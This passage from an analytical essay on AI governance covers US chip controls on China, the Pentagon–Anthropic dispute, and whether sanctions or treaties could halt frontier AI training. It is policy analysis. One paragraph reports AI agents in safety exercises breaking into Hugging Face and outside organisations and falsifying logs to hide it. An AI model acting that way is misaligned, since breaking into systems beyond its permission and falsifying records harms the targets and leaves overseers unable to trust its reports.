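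The department listed six other companies on the same day, including a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Alibaba says the subsidiary never diverted restricted chips. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* reports that these were the department's first additions to the list since October 2025. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, found a possible gap in the new listing, which lacks the usual clause covering goods made abroad with American technology. The export control office replied that its rules already cover advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

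A Chinese company can also use chips without importing them, by renting time in a foreign data centre. The Trump administration moved to limit this in November 2026. Foreign data centres with advanced American chips will need a licence to rent significant computing power to companies in countries such as China, and must check carefully who their customers are (Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026)). The rule is too new to have shown any effect. It will be hard to enforce, because a customer can rent computing power through a front company as easily as it can buy chips through one.

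China's production of AI chips has grown, but from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If his figure and CNAS's smuggling estimate are both about right, smugglers brought in nearly as many chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025, and the smuggled chips were usually better. Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking hundreds of them together, which uses much more electricity. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, and export controls on those machines may have held China back more than controls on finished chips.

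### Why did so few H200s reach China?

The H200 was much more powerful than any chip Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China since 2023. Yet by July 2026, seven months after Trump agreed to the sales, few had shipped. Conditions on the American licences slowed the process. The Chinese government had also been urging companies to buy domestic chips and was reluctant to let them become dependent on Nvidia again.

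An example with invented numbers shows why a country might turn down a better product. Suppose a company needs chips for ten years. Foreign chips would cost 10 units a year, home-made ones would cost 40 to develop and then 12 a year, and having no chips would cost 30 a year. As long as the company trusts its supplier, it imports chips for a total of 100 rather than making them for 160. If the supplier's government then cuts it off for good, going without would cost 300, so it develops its own.

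Suppose the foreign government lifts the cutoff after the company has spent the 40. Importing again would save the company 2 a year, but it would have to close its own production line, so another cutoff would leave it without chips for a year and cost it 30 instead of 10. If it sees a 20 per cent chance of that each year, the expected extra cost is 4 a year, twice what imports would save, so it keeps making its own chips. The company now values access to foreign chips less, so the government can no longer offer that access in exchange for something else.

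Chinese companies wanted more Nvidia chips than they could get, because Chinese-made chips were both weaker and scarce. It was the government in Beijing that was thinking about the next cutoff. In return for allowing sales of the H200, Trump asked only for a share of the revenue and set no limit on what Chinese developers could do with the chips.

### Did the controls slow China down or speed it up?

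The research group Epoch AI (2026) found that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) also starts from a lead of about seven months, citing the Epoch researcher Luke Emberson.

A seven-month gap can reflect a large difference in resources. If the computing power used to develop the best models grew fourfold every year, it would grow about 2.2-fold in seven months. A developer with less than half of its rival's computing power could then stay only seven months behind, if it was equally good at everything else.

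The lag does not measure the effect of the controls, because nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them. The controls added three months if those developers would otherwise have been four months behind, and nothing if they would have been seven months behind anyway. Epoch's average begins in 2023, just after the first controls, so it does not include an earlier period for comparison. The lag also depends on things other than chips. Chinese developers can read American research and train their models on American models' answers, which helps them keep up even when they are short of computing power.

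People who think the controls worked can cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. A chip shortage also limits how many customers a developer can serve and how many experiments it can run, which rankings of the best models don't measure.

The opposing argument is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won in open competition. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies mostly preferred Nvidia, and local chips struggled to find buyers. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had an obvious interest in blaming the controls, said Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022 and was already subsidising it heavily, so some of the shift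 to local chips would have happened anyway.

The two readings are compatible because they concern different periods. Controls can leave a country short of chips for several years while it builds an industry that later makes the controls useless. So far, the shortage is better documented than the later independence. Chinese developers say they are short of chips, they pay smugglers for them, and Chinese factories have not closed the gap. Whether the United States gains overall depends on how it uses the extra time, much as was true of the temporary limits on Iranian enrichment. The controls have not stopped any leading Chinese developer from training better models.

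### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government put heavy pressure on Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, to loosen its restrictions on military use. Anthropic had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

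The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to direct lethal weapons on its own, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered to help the defence department move to another supplier. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

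The two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Amodei replied on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. This was the larger threat, because it affected customers who had nothing to do with the Pentagon's use of Claude.

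Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His department also argued that it could not trust a supplier that might alter or disable its software during a war. Anthropic answered that the department makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. An elected government can reasonably refuse to let a contractor decide what its army may do, and a company can reasonably refuse to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe. Either side could have walked away from the contract, and the dispute became coercion when the government threatened to punish the company for doing so.

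Anthropic did not yield. The threat was credible and, by the company's account, put hundreds of millions of dollars or more at risk. But the government made it unclear what Anthropic would gain by yielding. Trump wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, and Hegseth called his decision final. Yet on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the department's negotiator emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said they were "very close". Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would undermine its founding purpose. A company that believes this may be about as hard to sway with material incentives as the Iranians who held their nuclear programme sacred.

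The government depended on Anthropic too. In April it was discussing using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. Like Pakistan in the 1980s, Anthropic had something Washington wanted, so a complete break would have hurt both the company and the government.

Anthropic could also ask American judges for protection, which Iran or Huawei could not do to much effect. It sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. The court also found that Anthropic had no way to access a model once the military had installed it. The judge, Rita Lin, added that the department was still free to choose another supplier.

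The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled two to one for the department in the other case on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

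The department can therefore go on removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work, though the rest of the government can still buy it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create a legal risk for contractors that use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

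The pressure may still have worked on other developers. Judge Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Hegseth had told the company in February that the department's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. That agreement reportedly had safeguards of its own, and nothing in the court record shows that OpenAI signed out of fear. But any developer now considering restrictions on military use of its models knows that it risks similar treatment.

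## Could sanctions and negotiation halt an AI developer?

A government determined to halt an AI company subject to its laws could probably do so. A company abroad would be harder to stop, and a rival state would have to agree to stop. The United States has the most leverage over all three, but it is also home to the leading AI companies, and its government wants them to stay ahead.

To train an AI model, developers use thousands of specialised chips to process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers called weights. The finished weights are a computer file that anyone who has it can copy within hours and run on far fewer chips than the training took. This makes a rollback nearly impossible to check. Inspectors could weigh the uranium that Iran kept after 2015, but nobody can prove that a company has deleted its last copy of a model. A freeze on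 new training, or a cap on its size, is more realistic because a large training run still needs a large data centre.

| Condition | Company at home | Company abroad | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Nearly total | High if it needs the coercer's chips or customers | Partial, and mutual |
| Stage | The government can forbid a run before it starts | Too late once the company publishes its weights | Nobody knows how close the dangerous stage is |
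| Assurance | Good if the law binds competitors too | Poor unless the terms are clear | Poor while the coercer wants to stay ahead |
| Secrecy | Difficult | Possible through front companies | Possible for research and small clusters of chips |
| Prestige | Mostly the founders' | The company may be a national champion | Leadership in AI is a national goal |
| Civilian use | Customers and investors object | Customers in several countries object | The whole economy is involved |

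### A company under the coercer's own law

A government does not need sanctions against a company on its own territory. It can pass a law, inspect the data centres and prosecute executives who disobey. A large training run would be difficult to hide, because it can use as much electricity as a city and hundreds of employees know about it. The company could try to move abroad, but it would need a country with enough chips and a government willing to take the risk. Courts are the main obstacle. When the US government tried to punish Anthropic in 2026, it relied on existing laws that judges disagreed about. A halt would be more likely to survive a court challenge if Congress had clearly authorised it.

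A company's main worry about stopping is usually its competitors. In an invented example, two companies each value the lower risk of an accident at 10 units if both pause and 4 if only one does. Pausing together costs each company 5 in delay, so both would gain 5. But a company that pauses alone loses 30 in business to the other, which gains the same amount. Each therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does. A fine of 30 for continuing would make both pause, so neither would pay it.

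Without such a law, developers have paused only briefly. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and falsified logs to hide it, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it described that month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September the Associated Press reported a wider pause at OpenAI after further incidents.

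These pauses show that a developer will stop some work when its own systems alarm it, but they are weak evidence that it would accept a long halt. Each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and outsiders could do little to check. A pause of a few weeks also gives competitors little time to pull ahead. Anthropic once pledged to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. *The end of voluntary pauses*, published by the newsletter Transformer in February 2026, reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company in the invented example would behave the same way.

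The US government has not offered to solve this problem by law. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force and does not require anyone to pause. In November, Trump said his government opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, but added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That month, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks.

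Even a complete American halt would not stop developers elsewhere. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants a worldwide halt, so they have no obvious reason to understate what a national halt could achieve.

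### A company abroad

The European Union has written penalties for foreign developers into law. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act's heaviest fines, up to 7 per cent, are for banned uses of AI such as social scoring. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it.

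Unlike American pressure on Huawei, these penalties have clear terms. A company that meets its duties can keep selling and avoid the fine. But the duties concern safety, copyright and disclosure, and none caps the size of a training run. If Europe demanded a halt, its leverage would depend on how much of a company's revenue came from Europe. A developer that earned a fifth of its revenue there could leave the market and continue training at home.

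The United States has more leverage over foreign developers because they want its chips. But chip controls have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them, and a demand to halt would be harder to meet than the demand that ZTE obey export law. A company that makes only AI models might go out of business if it stopped developing new ones, so it would have little reason to comply. A large group that also sells phones, advertising or cloud storage could stop its most advanced training and survive. Sanctions should therefore work better on a diversified group, if its government lets it comply.

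Timing matters more with a company abroad than with one at home. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A penalty imposed after publication may discourage the next model, but it cannot undo the downloads. Chang Hsien-yi's flight in 1988 helped the United States end Taiwan's programme because the reactor and its fuel were still in one place. Exposing a leak of a model's weights, by contrast, comes too late to contain them.

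### A rival state

American economic pressure worked best on governments that depended on the United States much more than it depended on them. But China can hurt the United States in return. In November 2026 China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against new American limits on chips. China had also suspended its ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, all metals with important industrial uses, but the suspension was due to expire that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

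Assurance is an even bigger problem. The chip controls come with no demand that China could meet, so Chinese leaders have little reason to think that restraint would end the controls. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said US companies must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On 1 December China's commerce ministry called the American rules an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. If the United States asked China to halt for the sake of safety, China could reasonably suspect the United States of trying to win the race.

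In most of the weapons cases, the United States asked other countries to give up something it meant to keep itself. It could hardly persuade China to stop training advanced models while American companies continued. A halt would have to bind both countries, which makes the missile treaties with the Soviet Union a closer precedent than the pressure on South Korea or Iran. The leader would give up the chance to extend its lead and the follower would give up the chance to catch up, so each could think the other had the better deal. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

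The lead is only about seven months. Finke argues that a larger lead would let the signatories wait for good evidence that AI had become safe before they relaxed the limits. With a small lead, each government has more reason to insist on conditions it can easily check.

It is also unclear whether a deal now would count as early or late. A nuclear programme has recognisable hurdles, such as producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI system, so two governments could look at the same model and disagree about how much time they had left. This uncertainty could help if both became frightened, but more often it probably encourages delay, because stopping brings immediate losses and the danger is disputed.

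How quickly the target can finish also matters in Coe's condition for a lasting deal. In his formula, *λ* is the chance that a cheating target finishes within a given period, *C* is the damage the punishment can do, and *S* is the advantage of succeeding. Even if inspectors were certain to detect cheating, the deal could last only if *C* was at least *λS*. With the earlier values of 10 for *C* and 30 for *S*, *λ* could be no higher than one-third.

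*λ* could rise sharply if AI learned to do AI research. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for this range from 2028 to 2033, and warn that substantially superhuman AI might follow within months or a few years. A secret project could then succeed before other governments had agreed on a response. Coe also assumes that the coercer would go to war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could easily convince the other that it would fight over a training run. A weaker punishment means a smaller *C* and an even lower limit on *λ*.

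### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to report AI incidents to each other and to hold another round of talks. The White House promised that this round would take place by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry had confirmed the arrangement.

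Neither government has publicly explained in detail how the incident channel would work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other. He thought an agent breaking into websites in the other country was a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

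Bessent said in a November speech that the two governments were setting up this channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International. He also hoped to exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Agreed tests could eventually give negotiators a common measure of danger, which a compute limit alone cannot provide.

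Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation by itself. VOA notes that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The understanding limits one use of AI but does not restrict its development.

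Trump also said both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. That statement is hard to reconcile with his opposition to rules that would "control or stifle" AI, unless he meant narrow rules on matters such as military use.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN, but by early December it was still unclear whether the meeting had taken place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would go further than reporting accidents but would still stop well short of a halt. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit might already have achieved nearly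 as much as relations between the two countries would allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe that it can catch up.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would go much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could later join. The coalition would limit the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer could use to train a model.

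| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No restriction |

The upper limit on training is strict. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. Anyone could already download both models when the draft appeared. Companies could keep running existing models, so customers could still use them, which makes the proposal easier to accept than a demand to close the industry. It would cap new training and freeze the most advanced capabilities, but would not try to roll back existing ones.

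To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster of 16 would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. A hundred such clusters working together without losing efficiency could reach the upper threshold in a week. The coalition could therefore tolerate a few hidden clusters, but would have to find a large network of them before the network reached the upper threshold.

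A limit on computing power also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If better methods halved the required computing power every year, after three years a training run at the limit could match one that takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, twice what R1 needed. The draft therefore restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a small team can come up with a new idea and share it by email. A training method can also take up less space than the centrifuge designs that Iraqi scientists hid in their gardens.

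The coalition would offer countries outside the agreement security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to those that refused to join, and could add sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it would disrupt their work towards superintelligence. If the United States and China acted together, most countries would find this pressure hard to resist, because few could build an advanced chip industry alone. Sanctions would work much less well against the United States or China. If one of them cheated, the other would have roughly the leverage it has now.

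Scher and colleagues think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they accept that the political will does not exist, that further progress in AI could make the plan less effective, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. The risk of leaks is a serious obstacle because the data centres used to train new models may also run military systems and hold commercial secrets, which puts AI close to the "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe describe. As a partial remedy, the draft suggests putting tamper-resistant devices on the chips. These might show what kind of work a chip was doing while revealing less than an inspector would learn, but they still have to be developed.

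### How would a halt end?

A government may refuse to enter an agreement if it sees no way out. In a paper presented in July 2026, Finke looks at when signatories should relax a limit on AI training. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and that no signatory can physically stop another's development. The main reason to comply would then be to avoid damage to a government's reputation. Judging by the history of weapons programmes, this is a weak penalty, because governments have often put up with a bad reputation for decades.

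Finke examines earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly deal with a member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim. He then compares several ways of ending an AI agreement.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
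| None | Nothing to argue about | The limit may outlast the danger |
| Fixed date | Easy to check | Developers can prepare to race when it expires |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Protects national sovereignty | Others may dispute whether the events justify it |
| Approval by experts | Takes account of progress in safety | Governments may disagree with the experts |

He recommends that the limit first hold for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would specify when AI development could safely resume. A signatory could leave in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken about that long, so the other signatories would have some time to respond if an outsider suddenly began to catch up. The notice is short by treaty standards and would fall at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements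 in an earlier study.

This plan tries to avoid the main weakness of the 2015 agreement with Iran, whose limits were due to expire even if nothing else had improved. But it leaves the hardest question to a body that does not yet exist. Companies with money at stake would lobby that body, and a government that disliked its conditions could threaten to leave. The plan also assumes that leaders will come to fear AI about as much as leaders in the 1960s feared nuclear war. Many AI scientists and executives have signed a statement comparing the two risks, but Trump's remarks in November do not suggest that he shares their view.

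### Warnings and shared benefits

Other proposals would require governments to give up less. Mark Daley suggested in August 2026 that governments warn each other before large training runs. The closest weapons precedent is a 1988 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. The agreement made a test less likely to be mistaken for an attack, but it didn't limit the missiles.

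Notice of a training run could serve a similar purpose. The other government could check the notice against satellite pictures, chip sales and electricity use. If the notices kept matching the evidence, both sides would have a record of honesty before they tried to negotiate a cap. An unannounced run would be an early sign of cheating. Notice comes before the run starts, whereas the American and Chinese incident channel would be used only after something had gone wrong. The EU already has a one-way version in its AI Act, which requires developers to notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or when they know that it will.

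Prior warning also has a drawback, because a competitor learns when a new model is coming and roughly how large it will be, and might respond by starting a larger run of its own. Governments could limit this risk by announcing only that a run would exceed an agreed size, though the warning would then be less useful for safety.

A more generous approach is to share the benefits of AI with countries that agree not to develop the most powerful systems themselves. This resembles the promise of reactors to North Korea. A country would get computing power, or access to advanced models for medicine, science and business, and would lose them if it broke the agreement. That would give it a reason to comply, and the supplier could lawfully see how it used the chips.

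The recipient has to believe that the supply will last. If it values its own programme at 30 units and sees a 40 per cent chance that the supplier will cut it off and leave it with nothing, the offer must be worth at least 50. Beijing's reluctance to let Chinese companies depend on Nvidia again suggests that fear of a cutoff can outweigh the appeal of a better product. Putting the data centres on the recipient's territory, or using several suppliers, would make a cutoff less likely to succeed, but would also weaken the penalty for cheating.

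Finke mentions another way to enforce an agreement without relying on goodwill. Signatories would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt another's development by withholding its key. This would punish a violator quickly, without a war or months of persuading other countries to impose sanctions. But a government could also use its key to blackmail the others over an unrelated dispute. No major power is likely to accept that risk before it trusts the technology and the other key holders.

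### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Critics say AI is too unlike a weapon for the comparison to hold. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine. No one tried to stop the spread of electricity by treaty. A country that gave up nuclear weapons could still have a modern economy, but one that gave up better AI might fall behind in medicine, industry and defence, so it would want far more in return than South Korea or Libya did.

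They also doubt that restricting computing power can control AI the way restricting uranium controls nuclear weapons. Nobody can make a uranium bomb without enough uranium, however clever the design, but a clever programmer can get the same AI performance from fewer chips. Developers can improve a finished model by giving it more time to work on each answer, so a limit on training does not fully limit what the model can do. Thieves could also make thousands of copies of a stolen model, whereas nuclear material is dangerous only where it is.

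Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to stop the spread of AI is impractical and harmful. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and falling costs are letting more people build them. Enforcing a ban would require intrusive controls and leave a few companies and governments in charge of the technology, exposing everyone else if one of them failed or abused its power. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, for example by improving computer security, which works best if defenders also have wide access to AI.

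Another objection is that the case for halting AI rests largely on forecasts, whereas the world saw what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and physicists could calculate what larger ones would do. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. A critic can reply that this is a poll of opinions about something that has never happened. If governments halt AI development and the danger turns out to be small, they will have delayed useful medicines and given themselves new powers of surveillance for nothing.

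Talking about AI as if it were a bomb may encourage governments to race for it. A leader who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world has a reason to speed up and to distrust any offer of a pause. Bessent's insistence on keeping the American lead suggests that governments can hold this belief even while they talk about safety.

The critics are right that weapons policy offers no ready-made way to halt AI. Their objections to treating AI as one thing are particularly strong, since most AI systems have nothing to do with superintelligence and there is no good reason to ban them. But the case for a cap depends on a narrower claim, that the most advanced training requires large numbers of chips that few companies can make. This is true for now, though cheaper training, better methods and Chinese chip production could all make it less true over time. A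 checkable cap is therefore most feasible in the next few years, but the evidence of danger may still be too disputed then for governments to want one.
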